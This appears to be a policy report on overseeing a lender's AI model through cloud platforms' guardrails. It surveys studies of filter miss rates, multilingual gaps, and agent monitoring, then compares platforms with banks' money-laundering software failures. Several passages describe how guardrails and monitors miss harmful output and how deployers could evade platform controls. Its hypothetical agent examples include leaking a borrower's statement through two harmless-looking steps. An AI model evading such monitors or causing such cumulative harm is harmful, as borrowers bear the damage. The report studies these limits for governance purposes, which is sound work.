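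In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), a team at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested open-source guardrails on investment services. They had people try to provoke risky exchanges, then ran the guardrails on the results. The guardrails missed most of the risks. When investment firms market their services, even a polite statement can break the rules by being unbalanced or by leaving out something that would change its meaning. The study did not cover consumer loans or test Amazon's or Microsoft's filters.

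The test closest to the lender's case uses Chinese rules. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drew 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 regulatory documents, including lending fraud and breaches of consumer rights. Financial experts labelled 1,020 question-and-answer pairs. The best general-purpose model scored an F1 of 78.7 on the questions and 64.1 on the answers, while a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 90.2 and 85.4.

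That comparison probably overstates the specialised model's advantage, since the same team at Alibaba Cloud built both the model and the test, and drew the training data and the test cases from the same source. Scores were lower on answers partly because 73% of the questions broke a rule but only 31% of the answers did, and F1 tends to fall as violations become rarer. Still, a 21-point gap on answers is large. The experts agreed on only 86.9% of labels at first, so no filter could have matched all of them.

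In about 30 of the pairs, roughly one in nine of those with a harmless question, the answer was unlawful. The rate for an ordinary assistant could be much lower, because some of the answers came from models whose safety training the researchers had removed. A filter that reads only the customer's message would miss all of these cases.

Using a bigger general model as the judge may not help with professional advice. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports that GPT-4 recognised 97% of direct requests about fraud as harmful, but only 30% of those in the "expert advice" category. GPT-4 is old now, and a newer model might do better. But even a capable judge has little basis for a decision if it does not know which advice the law restricts. Dou and colleagues found that their model could apply an institution's own policies using only the policy documents,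 which suggests that the lender's most useful contribution may be a clear written policy.

### Polish, Malay and Singlish

AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that guardrails are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported" and advises customers to test the languages they need. It also distinguishes languages for which it has tuned its models from those it has only tested.

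Guardrails can miss far more harmful content in languages other than English. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation tool stopped 59.7% of harmful prompts in English but 29.4% in nine Southeast Asian languages. On *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test based on written policies, the tool caught at most about 1% of the harmful content. Language alone can't explain a score that low. The policies themselves probably account for much of it, since the tool did almost as badly on some of the rules in *Poly-Guard*.

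A lender may not notice such a failure. According to *SingGuard* (2026), several guardrails keep high precision outside English by flagging very little, so almost every flag is correct but most harmful content gets through. If the lender's filter did this in Polish, Polish-speaking customers would rarely complain about wrongful refusals, and staff might take the lack of complaints as a sign that the filter works. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, calls English results a "deceptive ceiling" for the same reason.

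Better training can close most of the gap. The guardrail in *IndicGuard* (2026), trained on ten Indian languages, scored within about 0.01 of its English F1 of 0.89 on those languages. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small filter built for Singapore that scored 87.1 on Singlish (the local form of English), against 64.0 for OpenAI's tool. Adding random typing errors, which are common when people write to a lender from a phone, lowered the filter's score to 85.6 and OpenAI's to 52.2.

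### Harmless steps that add up

An agent can do harm without taking any step that looks harmful. Suppose the lender's assistant could also edit contact details. Someone asks it to change the email address on a borrower's account, and later to send a full statement to the address on file. Both requests are routine, but if that person is not the borrower, the assistant has given a stranger the borrower's financial history.

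*PASTABench* (2026) notes that existing guardrails typically judge each decision separately, which makes this kind of build-up hard to detect. Some newer ones review the whole sequence, but only after it has finished and the statement has gone out. A useful monitor would have to track the earlier steps and interrupt before the one that can't be undone.

Context seems to help with ordinary conversations too. Kang and colleagues tested guardrails on single messages and on whole conversations in two fields, computer code and cybersecurity, and nearly all did better on the conversations. Foundry's input check for harmful content covers only the user's latest message, so it lacks that advantage.

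*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) examines the harm agents cause by failing to take necessary actions. The assistant might move the borrower's due date to the 5th but leave the automatic withdrawal unchanged, so the money leaves her account on the 1st, before her wages arrive. A guardrail that looks for forbidden actions would miss this error because every action the assistant took was safe.

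None of the three comparisons of commercial filters covers agents that use tools, so the lender has no independent error rate for the part of its assistant that can move a payment.

### Compared with no filter, or a home-made one

A filter that stops only half the harm is still useful. The most direct measure of how much filters stop comes from the real failures that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, 33 of which Azure's filters would have flagged. The sample may understate how much filters help, since failures they had stopped would never have reached the newspapers.

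The best evidence on agents comes from *AgentGuard* (2026), which tested a research system that added 15 guardrails to a coding agent. Three reviewers compared 300 runs with the guardrails to what the agent did without them. They counted 129 runs in which the guardrails prevented a harmful or abnormal action, and in 100 of those the agent still finished all its legitimate work. They also found 32 adverse effects. Most were harmless tasks left undone, but in seven runs the guardrails introduced a new problem. The average cost per run rose by 2.5%. The system had learned its guardrails from coding agents' past mistakes, so a general-purpose filter on a lender's agent would probably help less.

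The case for a platform's filter is weaker when the alternative is a home-made one. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues tested specialised products and found that general models did better when simply asked whether a request was harmful. By 2026 the best specialised filters had caught up. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, a free model from OpenAI, caught 93.5% of harmful requests with 0.3% false alarms when given a prompt of a few short sentences. This cost about $64 per million messages. The lender could easily afford that, but each check took about 0.7 seconds, against 0.2 for the fastest good filters.

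Some general models would not be suitable as guardrails. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the general models it tested wrongly flagged 33% of harmless content on average. All four dedicated guardrails had a lower false-alarm rate than that average, but they could miss more harm outside the areas their makers had documented.

No study in this report compares a platform's filter with one that a small business built and ran on its own customers' messages. The platform's most likely advantage is that someone else has already built the filter and maintains it. A homemade filter is cheap to run but easy to get wrong. When Waibl and colleagues replaced their short prompt with a longer one written like a policy, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell by about 8 points, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 10. To find out which prompt suited its model, the lender would have to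 test both on conversations that its own staff had already labelled.

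## Is a platform a regulatory intermediary?

Even a filter that misses half the unlawful replies could be useful to a regulator. A consumer credit regulator that supervises hundreds of lenders cannot read the conversations of their AI assistants, but the platforms can already scan them. Regulators in other fields often work through outsiders who have better access than they do, and researchers have studied how this succeeds and fails.

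### The regulator, the platform and the lender

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the common two-party view of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules and a target has to follow them. The intermediary works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect how the target behaves. The paper calls this the regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model.

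The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors to check all imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who monitor the imports. The accreditors and auditors form a chain of intermediaries, which gets longer if someone has to accredit the accreditors.

In the lender's case, the credit authority would be the regulator, the lender would be the target, and the platform would be the intermediary. The borrower is a beneficiary, meaning someone the rule protects, but beneficiaries can also act as intermediaries. A borrower who complains to the authority about a late fee helps it monitor the lender, though she can only complain about harm she has noticed.

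An intermediary may interpret a rule, help the target carry it out, monitor compliance, enforce the rule, and report to the regulator. Platforms do a version of most of these jobs. Amazon's automated reasoning checks turn a hardship policy into logical rules, Microsoft's questionnaire helps staff choose controls, and both companies' filters can monitor conversations and block them.

Interpreting a rule gives an intermediary a lot of power. A law may forbid lenders to mislead borrowers, but a platform that enforces it with a filter has to choose a category, a threshold and some examples of misleading replies. Abbott and colleagues point out that an intermediary that adapts a rule this heavily can become a second regulator, even unintentionally.

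Platforms report much less back to regulators. When Microsoft confirms that a customer has broken its terms, it emails the customer, which does not inform the customer's regulator. Suppose the filters at forty lenders kept flagging the same kind of reply about missed payments. The rule might be unclear, and the platform might be the only company able to notice the pattern. Feedback like this helps a regulator revise its rules, but it also lets the intermediary slant the account in its favour, for instance by blaming the rule for the filter's mistakes.

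### What a platform brings to the job

Regulators use intermediaries mainly for work that they can't do themselves or that intermediaries can do more cheaply. Abbott and colleagues list four things that intermediaries can offer: operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy.

Platforms do best on operational capacity, the practical ability to do the work. Access to the target is an important part of it, and a platform has about as much access to a deployer's AI system as an overseer could want, since every message passes through it. The tools for using that access are improving too. *AGL-1* cites Microsoft's Agent 365, which lets a company manage its AI agents from one place, and Google's registry and gateway for agents. An IBM product maps a company's AI systems to the policies, risks and regulatory requirements that apply to them, even when the systems run on different platforms.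 A credit authority could hardly build all this for every lender. But the platform has no access to the lender's loan accounts.

Platforms have only some of the expertise of a regulatory intermediary, which Abbott and colleagues say includes knowledge of the rules, of how targets behave and of local conditions. A platform's engineers can learn from an attack on one deployer and protect the others, but they know far less about lending than about AI. Bedrock's filters caught only about half of the finance violations in the test by Kang and colleagues. An authority could rely on a platform to enforce lending rules only if someone else supplied the knowledge of lending.

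The platform's independence is weaker, because the deployer it checks is also its customer. A cloud company would barely notice losing one small lender, so it can be strict with it, but it would certainly notice losing a large bank. An authority might therefore reasonably trust the same filter more at a small lender than at a large one, which is awkward because the large one has more borrowers. The cloud company has no independence at all when it checks an assistant that it runs for its own customers.

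Legitimacy means other people accept the intermediary's right to do the job. The lender accepted the platform's terms when it signed up, but the borrower never did, and she may not know the platform exists. If a filter blocks the assistant's answer about hardship arrangements, a company with no public mandate has limited what a licensed lender can tell her. Few people would mind a platform using that power to block child abuse images, but using it to block debt advice is harder to defend.

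An outsider can even undo a regulator's policy. *The Role of Third Parties in Regulatory Systems* (Black, 2024) gives an example from England and Wales, where the legal services regulator allowed solicitors to work in new kinds of business. Solicitors must have insurance, and insurers were reportedly unwilling to cover the new businesses, though Black says the evidence is anecdotal. A platform's filter that blocks anything resembling financial advice could likewise undo the policy of an authority that wants lenders to talk to struggling borrowers early.

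### An intermediary that nobody appointed

The credit regulator has usually not appointed the platform, but the platform can still be an intermediary, because Abbott and colleagues allow for tacit ones. A regulator can write a rule expecting a third party to act on it, without ever contacting that party. For example, it might make companies disclose something because it knows that campaigners will use the disclosures to put pressure on the companies. Similarly, an authority that ordered lenders to keep every automated conversation for six years, knowing that most would buy a platform's logging service, would be relying on platforms without appointing any.

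The definition still requires some connection with a regulator, so whether a platform is an intermediary depends on the rule. Ansari attributes Google's scan for child abuse images to Google's obligations as the platform's owner, so Google probably counts as an intermediary there. When Microsoft's default filter blocks a violent message, there may be no regulator involved, and Microsoft is acting more like a private rule-maker. When the lender's assistant gives a false answer about missed payments, a public rule applies, but a standard filter does not include it. The platform is therefore barely an intermediary for the rules that matter most to the borrower, unless the lender configures it to be one.

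Black makes a similar distinction between third parties that a regulator enrols by design and those that become part of the system through market practice. British financial regulators can enrol someone by design when they order a firm to appoint an outside expert to investigate part of its business. The firm pays for the expert, just as the lender pays for its platform, but the regulator sets the terms. The regulator could tell the expert to find out how many borrowers in difficulty got a wrong answer. The lender's settings determine what the platform looks for, and on Bedrock the results go into the lender's own storage.

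Other proposals would give appointed intermediaries a bigger role. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) applies the theory to AI through private regulators, which would sell oversight to AI companies under government supervision. Kira's *Regulatory intermediaries in content moderation* (2025) studies intermediaries that legislation creates to help oversee what online platforms remove.

"Appointment" also conflates whether an intermediary's role is official with how formal it is, two questions that *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) separates. A platform's role is very formal, with contracts and hundreds of pages of manuals, but it has almost no official status under credit law. An authority could easily mistake the paperwork for an official mandate.

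A tacit intermediary costs a regulator nothing, needs no new law, and is already operating. But it has no obligations to the regulator, so the platform's owner could change a default threshold overnight without telling an authority that relied on it. Black warns that regulators tend to assume such third parties are neutral and expert. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rules on how much capital banks had to hold relied on credit ratings, although nobody regulated the agencies that produced them.

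In a follow-up, *Enriching the RIT framework* (2017), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress that it also matters how intermediaries are selected and by whom. The lender selects the platform and may well do so for its price or range of models, whereas a regulator would have looked at the filters first. The regulator could regain some influence by telling lenders what their contracts with platforms must contain, which Black describes as a form of indirect regulation.

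The platform's owner may itself be a target of regulation, and its regulators may disagree. Black notes that competition authorities want an efficient market in cloud services, while financial regulators want spare capacity in case something fails. The owner may also face a more direct conflict. If Foundry's filter let an unlawful reply through, Microsoft could not report the lender's mistake to the credit authority without also reporting that its own product had missed it.

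The platforms' status could change. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) concluded that little policy addressed sites where people share AI models, and that both the EU's rules for online platforms and its AI Act covered them poorly. It also pointed out that earlier internet hosts became subject to extensive legal demands as public concern about content grew.

### Who could capture whom

In the model, capture means that one party dominates another to the point that the other can no longer do its regulatory job independently. The traditional worry is that companies will dominate their regulator, but adding a third party creates more ways for capture to occur.

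| Form of capture | How it usually happens | How it could look for an AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| The target captures the regulator | Companies win rules that suit them | Lenders persuade the authority to accept a platform's default filter as proof of compliance |
| The target captures the intermediary | The company that pays for the check gets a lenient one | A large bank threatens to move to another platform unless a filter is loosened |
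| The intermediary captures the regulator | The regulator depends on the intermediary's knowledge and adopts the rules it recommends | Platform owners shape a standard around the logs and dashboards they already sell |
| The regulator captures the intermediary | The regulator controls the intermediary, or uses it for show | An authority with too few inspectors points to platforms' filters as evidence that it is supervising AI |

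An intermediary can also protect against regulatory capture. If the regulator and the platform monitor each other, a lender that wants lenient treatment has to persuade both. This works only if the regulator can see what the platform does and lenders cannot easily move to a more lenient platform.

Capture of the regulator by the platform's owner seems the most likely of the four, because it can happen without threats or bad faith. An authority that knows little about filters will naturally ask the companies that build them what a good rule would look like. Abbott and colleagues describe the same thing among inspection firms, which press for rules that can be checked on paper because desk checks are cheaper and more consistent than site visits. For an AI platform, the equivalent would be a rule that lenders must have a filter and keep its logs. Every platform could satisfy that rule, but the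 authority would not learn from it how many borrowers had received a wrong answer.

*Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* applies the model to the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, with large online platforms as the intermediaries and their users as the targets. The paper argues that the platforms captured what EU regulators had promised would be a new "constitution" for the internet. But a law can also fall short of such a promise because governments had to compromise with each other, so the shortfall does not prove capture.

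### From training runs to payment dates

The best-developed proposal for making cloud companies official intermediaries is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), though it addresses a different problem. It recommends that governments use compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, to oversee the most advanced AI systems. Part of its case is that other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and banks keep records and look out for money laundering.

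They propose four roles. The right-hand column below applies each one to the lender's assistant, which was not the case they had in mind.

| Role | Overseeing advanced AI | Checking the lender's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect a valuable model from thieves | Protect borrowers' messages and the stored logs |
| Record-keeper | Record who the customer is and how much computing power it uses | Record messages, replies and changes to accounts |
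| Verifier | Confirm the customer's identity and whether it is running a very large training job | Find out whether a reply about a loan was lawful |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off the customer's computing power | Block a reply, stop a tool, or suspend the lender |

The security role carries over to deployment platforms almost unchanged. The other roles are harder to transfer, mainly because they rely on frontier model training being easy to detect. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which takes tens of thousands of top-end chips running for months, and very few customers can afford that. A compute provider can also estimate the number of operations from billing and hardware data, without reading anything the customer has written.

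The number of operations is useful because dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first in models that took a lot of computing power to train. No similar measure works for the lender, because a false answer about missed payments takes about as much computing power as a true one. Someone has to read the answer and know the rule. Heim and colleagues concluded that compute providers could not yet verify such details without access to customers' code or data, and they considered such access unacceptable as a routine practice.

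Unlike a compute provider, a deployment platform runs the model and can filter every message, so it can do things that Heim and colleagues thought compute providers could not, such as stopping one harmful reply while leaving the rest of the service running. But this raises greater privacy concerns, because records of the assistant's conversations are about borrowers' wages, debts and lost jobs, while records of a training run are mostly about a company. Ansari compares checking individual queries to the surveillance of communications, and notes that it is unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow enough checking for effective enforcement.

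Enforcement by a platform also affects more people than enforcement by a compute provider. The developer loses time and money if a compute provider halts a training run, while every borrower loses the assistant if a platform suspends the lender, including the one who needs to move a payment by tomorrow.

Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their analysis, though they thought the same four roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. They acknowledged that a provider with close ties to an AI developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggested whistleblower schemes, outside scrutiny and possibly licences for providers.

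Ansari's 2026 paper contends that the argument applies equally well to everyday use of AI, although nobody has worked out how this would work in practice. Checking the identity of a few large customers is much easier than tracing millions of small requests, many of which come from other software. Ansari is fairly optimistic about the technology, since 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI in use rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. Ansari rates ten of the 20 as primary levers for platforms, seven for a national regulator and one for voluntary industry schemes.

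Some of this technology is already used for an intermediary's work. Google's platform, for example, keeps prompts and responses for certain advanced models, including Claude Fable, for 60 days, regardless of the developer's data retention policy. The lender therefore could not rely only on a developer's promise to delete conversations to know what records exist.

"Commercially available" is a low bar, however. Ansari also rated the 20 mechanisms against people who are trying to get round them.

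| Resources of the person or organisation evading the controls | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The figures in this table are one author's judgements. A second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness, but nobody re-rated these figures. The pattern is still plausible, since a deployer can switch off a filter or move elsewhere and a user can't. It is also a problem for the idea of the platform as an intermediary, because the authority's target is the lender and the platform's tools are better at controlling the lender's customers.

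Monitoring works best for misuse that is rare, serious and easy to recognise. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an automated system that would keep and inspect logs only when a very precise signal pointed to a particular danger, such as work on a pathogen, so most conversations would stay private. This design doesn't fit the lender's problems, because bad advice about interest looks much like good advice, and a filter whose flags are right 8% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, would mostly open innocent conversations. The paper also cautions that even serious misuse may not need enough computing power to stand out.

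### Models that anyone can download

The main objection is that a deployer does not have to use a platform. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. Ansari concedes that a platform's controls then lose their effect, because the platform receives no requests to meter, filter or refuse.

The same model can run with or without a platform's checks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, both as downloads and through Microsoft's platform. It observes that a government could run these models on a classified network without connecting to OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. The lender could similarly run one on a server in its own office, and no platform would see the borrower's message.

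How many deployers will do this depends on what they would gain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the trade-off for businesses. A hosted model comes with updates and the provider's controls. With a downloaded model, a business can keep its data on its own premises, adapt the model and decide when to change versions, but it has to run and maintain the model itself. A large bank might want that control, but a lender with a small software team went to a platform largely to avoid the work, so it is unlikely to leave just to escape a filter it can mostly configure.

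Many businesses that download a model would still run it on rented cloud computers. The cloud company would then be a compute provider in Heim and colleagues' sense. It could identify the customer and cut off the account, but it would normally not see the conversations. An authority that counted the lender as "on a major cloud" might wrongly assume that someone was filtering the lender's assistant.

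*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models would push the risk into places that are harder to see and govern. It prefers controls built into AI chips, along with legal responsibility for companies that distribute open models commercially. Chip-level controls might help with very large training runs, but they would not stop a model on a modest computer from giving a false answer about missed payments.

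The objection has a simpler answer for a business like the lender. The lender has a licence, an address and customers who can complain, so the credit authority can demand its records and test its assistant wherever the model runs. The objection is much stronger in the case of a fraudster posing as a lender, whom a platform's abuse monitoring might have caught. If the fraudster runs a downloaded model at home, no platform is monitoring its use, and the authority has no licence to revoke.

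## What happened when banks bought compliance software?

Banks have had an arrangement like the lender's for years. The law requires them to look for signs of money laundering (passing off the proceeds of crime as honest income), but a large bank handles too many payments for its staff to check, so banks buy software to do most of the checking. This software is a kind of RegTech, or regulatory technology, which firms use to meet legal, compliance and reporting duties. The supplier knows how the software works, the bank knows its customers, and a public authority depends on both. Supervisors have inspected many of these banks and published their findings, so the record is much longer than for AI platforms.

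### From a new account to a report

Suppose a woman opens a business account for her café and tells the bank she expects to deposit about $20,000 a month. The bank confirms her identity, checks her name against sanctions lists and gives her a risk rating. Under American law, banks are expected to understand the purpose of each customer relationship well enough to build a risk profile, according to *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued against TD Bank. The café owner's estimate gives the bank an idea of what is normal for her.

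Next, the bank's own systems copy her details into the monitoring software, along with records of her account and every payment. The software applies rules, which the industry calls scenarios. A simple one might raise an alert whenever an account receives more than $9,000 in cash within five business days. Some systems also use statistical models that compare each customer with similar ones.

One month the café pays in $60,000 in cash. The software raises an alert, and an investigator at the bank looks into it. If the owner catered a festival, for example, the investigator closes the alert. If the investigator finds no good explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. This duty covers transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, and the bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts.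 The bank must also report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they look suspicious, which takes no judgement.

Suppliers sell something for nearly every step. The split varies from bank to bank, but it usually looks roughly like this.

| Step | What a supplier often provides | What the bank usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Identity checks and sanctions screening | Deciding whether to accept the customer and how risky she is |
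| Data feed | A list of the records that the software needs | Extracting the records and making sure they all arrive |
| Rules or models | The software and a set of ready-made scenarios | Choosing scenarios, setting thresholds and adding new ones |
| Alerts | A queue for investigators to work through | Hiring enough investigators |
| Human review | Sometimes contract staff | Deciding whether the activity makes sense |
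| Report to the authorities | Sometimes filing software | Deciding to report, and answering for the decision |

The supplier mostly performs tasks, in the sense used earlier, and leaves the bank with work that is mostly judgement. The bank's share is easier to neglect, because the software will run without it.

### What European supervisors found

The broadest evidence comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that reports on money laundering risks every two years. Its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (July 2025) draws on a questionnaire covering 2022 to 2024. The EBA sent it to the 58 authorities that supervise financial firms for money laundering risks, and 52 of them, from 29 European states, replied. Half of the authorities saw money laundering risks in how firms use RegTech (compliance technology), and 15% thought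 the risk had grown.

| What supervisors reported about RegTech | Share of supervisors |
|---|---|
| Significant or very significant risk from outsourcing it | 55% |
| Significant or very significant risk from automated tools without adequate safeguards | 46% |
| Firms lack the in-house skills and experience to use it well | 36% |
| Significant or very significant risk from "unthinking" use of customer-check, monitoring or screening tools | More than a third |
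| Significant risk from tools that firms had not tested, could not explain or could not show to be effective | A third |
| Significant risk from reliance on a small number of products | 32% |
| Good practices in its use | 29% |

Each of the 52 authorities that responded accounts for about two percentage points, so the order of the lower rows means little. Outsourcing is a clearer concern, and the authorities mainly doubted whether firms, particularly banks, other lenders, payment firms and issuers of electronic money, were properly overseeing their large outsourcing arrangements.

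Most of the complaints are about the buyers, who had not tested the software or lacked the staff to run it. A smaller EBA review of fast-growing financial technology firms also found that they often had too few people to deal with the alerts their tools produced, and that some of those people did not know enough to analyse them.

The EBA also criticises off-the-shelf tools that do not fit the firms using them, and notes that standard screening tools often cannot implement the EU's increasingly complex sanctions. A tool that compares names can detect a customer who is on a sanctions list, but it is much less useful for enforcing a ban on selling certain machine parts, because the bank would need to know what its customer is paying for.

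The EBA's other main source on RegTech is EuReCA, its database of serious weaknesses supervisors have found in individual firms. For 2023 and 2024, it lists 277 material weaknesses linked to RegTech, at more than half of the institutions supervisors reported.

The EBA stated the finding more strongly in its summaries than in its detailed section, which says only that the weaknesses were "linked to" RegTech. The opinion at the front says that serious compliance failures were due, at least in part, to improper use of RegTech. The press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), says that over half of serious compliance failures involved improper use. It also counts failures, whereas the detailed section counts institutions. A bank with ten weaknesses would count towards the detailed section's finding even if only one of them involved software.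 The detailed section's more cautious wording is the one to rely on.

Even that version is hard to interpret, because the database holds only firms where supervisors had already found serious problems. If nearly every bank uses monitoring software, a bank with poor compliance will usually have some weakness involving software, just as it will usually have some weakness involving staff. To learn whether RegTech makes compliance worse, someone would have to compare firms that use it with similar firms that don't, and there are probably few large banks that don't.

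The EBA thinks RegTech has significant benefits. It wants supervisors to promote good practices such as smoother workflows, risk profiles that change with the customer's behaviour, and efficient handling of large amounts of data.

### The rules TD Bank never adapted

Enforcement cases show in more detail how a bank can have monitoring software and still miss the activity the software was meant to find. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking anti-money-laundering rules. It agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case, and FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty. TD admitted the facts in its guilty pleas but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

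TD installed its monitoring system in 2008. According to FinCEN, it used some of its vendor's "off-the-shelf" scenarios without considering whether they suited its products or risks. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* states that TD's monitoring excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

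TD's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a bank can have rules that flag very little. TD launched Zelle for personal accounts in 2017 and about three years later applied rules designed for wire transfers to it. One rule raised an alert when an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. But Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. TD expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

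In 2021 an employee noticed unusual transactions possibly linked to human trafficking and referred them by hand. Many of the accounts had used Zelle or similar services, and the software had flagged none of that activity.

TD's staff understood much of this and proposed new rules, but each one would have produced more alerts for someone to read. In 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 alerts waiting, and its managers prided themselves on keeping compliance costs flat. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives, so staff could remove countries but not add them. Managers later described new rules as "regrettable spend" unless the bank absolutely needed them.

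So TD set its thresholds partly by what its investigators could handle. The lender could do the same if its staff had to read eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one, as in the earlier example. The easiest way to reduce that workload is to make the filter less sensitive, and nobody outside the company would notice.

TD also stopped adjusting its scenarios while it upgraded its software between late 2016 and 2019, and again when it began moving to a different vendor. Each pause probably made sense for the engineers, who did not want the scenarios to change halfway through a migration. But the old scenarios stayed in place for years while customers took up new ways of paying.

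### Payments that never reached the software

At Metro Bank in Britain, the software never checked many of the payments it was supposed to check. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £16.7 million, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains the fault. Metro switched on its automated monitoring in June 2016. If a customer opened an account and made a payment on the same day, the account record was missing from the data feed. The software could not match the payment to an account, so it rejected the payment and kept rejecting that customer's payments until the account record was updated.

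This error lasted about three years and affected roughly 166,000 accounts. Because of it and other rejected records, Metro failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion, about 6% of its transactions by number. The gap was also risky because someone who opens an account to move stolen money may well use it on the first day.

The software had put the rejected records into folders, but the bank had no regular process for reviewing the payments in them. Junior staff investigated and tried to warn their seniors in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018 a steering group agreed to review the issue, but somebody removed the decision from the final minutes, and the group did not discuss the issue again until April 2019.

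Metro eventually added a simple safeguard. From December 2020, its database sent the monitoring system a daily count of the records it should have received, and staff got an email if the totals did not match. Metro has since fixed the failings, which were not unusual. Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the FCA criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC, Santander and Metro within three years, and that faulty data was a recurring problem.

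### When another company runs the checks

TD and Metro ran their own systems. Coinbase Europe, a cryptocurrency firm based in Dublin, had an arrangement closer to the lender's, because its American sister company, Coinbase Inc., ran the monitoring for it. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), Coinbase Inc. screened the transactions, reviewed the alerts, and told Coinbase Europe which ones might need a report. Coinbase Europe made the final assessment, filed the reports, and remained legally responsible for the whole process.

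Five of the 21 scenarios for detecting high-risk activity did not work properly. For example, Banking Dive reports that the system missed wallet addresses containing special characters such as "&". For about a year, the scenarios failed to fully screen some 30.4 million transactions, 31% of the firm's total.

Coinbase Inc. fixed the fault promptly after finding it in April 2022. Ten months later, in February 2023, it sent Coinbase Europe a document describing the problem. Coinbase Europe did not follow up and did not understand the full scale of the problem until that autumn. The Central Bank of Ireland concluded that Coinbase Europe's controls for overseeing its sister company's work had been ineffective, and fined it about €21.5 million.

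The two companies had the same parent, so neither had an obvious commercial reason to withhold information from the other. A cloud platform has no such tie to the lender, though it may have a better routine for announcing faults to thousands of customers. Even a prompt announcement would be useless if nobody at the lender could tell what it meant for borrowers. Coinbase Europe already had a document containing the information.

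### Judgements hidden in code

The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger had described part of the problem years earlier, in his 2010 article *Technologies of Compliance*. According to Caroline Bradley's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Bamberger argued that programmers have to interpret the law to write compliance software. A regulator may deliberately choose a broad principle so that each firm has to think about its own circumstances, but software turns that principle into fixed rules.

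Several groups of experts help build compliance software, and they communicate imperfectly, so the bank's managers may not fully understand the assumptions in it. The regulator may know even less, because the programmers made their choices in private, without the public process used to make laws. Bamberger objected to leaving the interpretation of law to "private third-parties invisible to regulators".

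Bamberger's article came out in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Bradley mentions the Turner Review, a British inquiry that criticised regulators for accepting the market's over-reliance on complex mathematical models, including those used to work out how much capital banks should hold. Bamberger argues that the systems banks used to manage risk had become a source of risk. He convincingly explains how a bad assumption can stay hidden, but he doesn't establish how much of the crisis the software caused. Banks also made many bad loans knowingly.

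TD's Zelle rule is a good example of what Bamberger meant. The law required the bank to report what it had reason to suspect. The code set the threshold for suspicion at $10,000 in five days, which was reasonable for wire transfers but a poor fit for a phone app. Bamberger recommended more transparency, better technical expertise among regulators, closer cooperation between regulators and firms, and more room for human judgement. But TD's own staff could see the problem and said so repeatedly, which suggests that transparency inside a company does little if the people who can read the rule have no power to change it.

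### Box-ticking

An unsuitable rule can survive for years because following it still looks like compliance. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happens with employers and civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. These could help, but a company could have all of them and still treat people unfairly. Over time, judges came to accept these structures as evidence that a company was obeying the law, often without asking whether they worked.

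Edelman called this symbolic compliance. It lets the companies a law governs largely decide what the law means in practice. The everyday version is box-ticking, which is showing that a control exists without finding out whether it reduces the harm it is meant to prevent. This can happen without anyone lying, because a compliance officer has to show an examiner something, and it is much easier to show a policy or a piece of software than to show that a crime was prevented.

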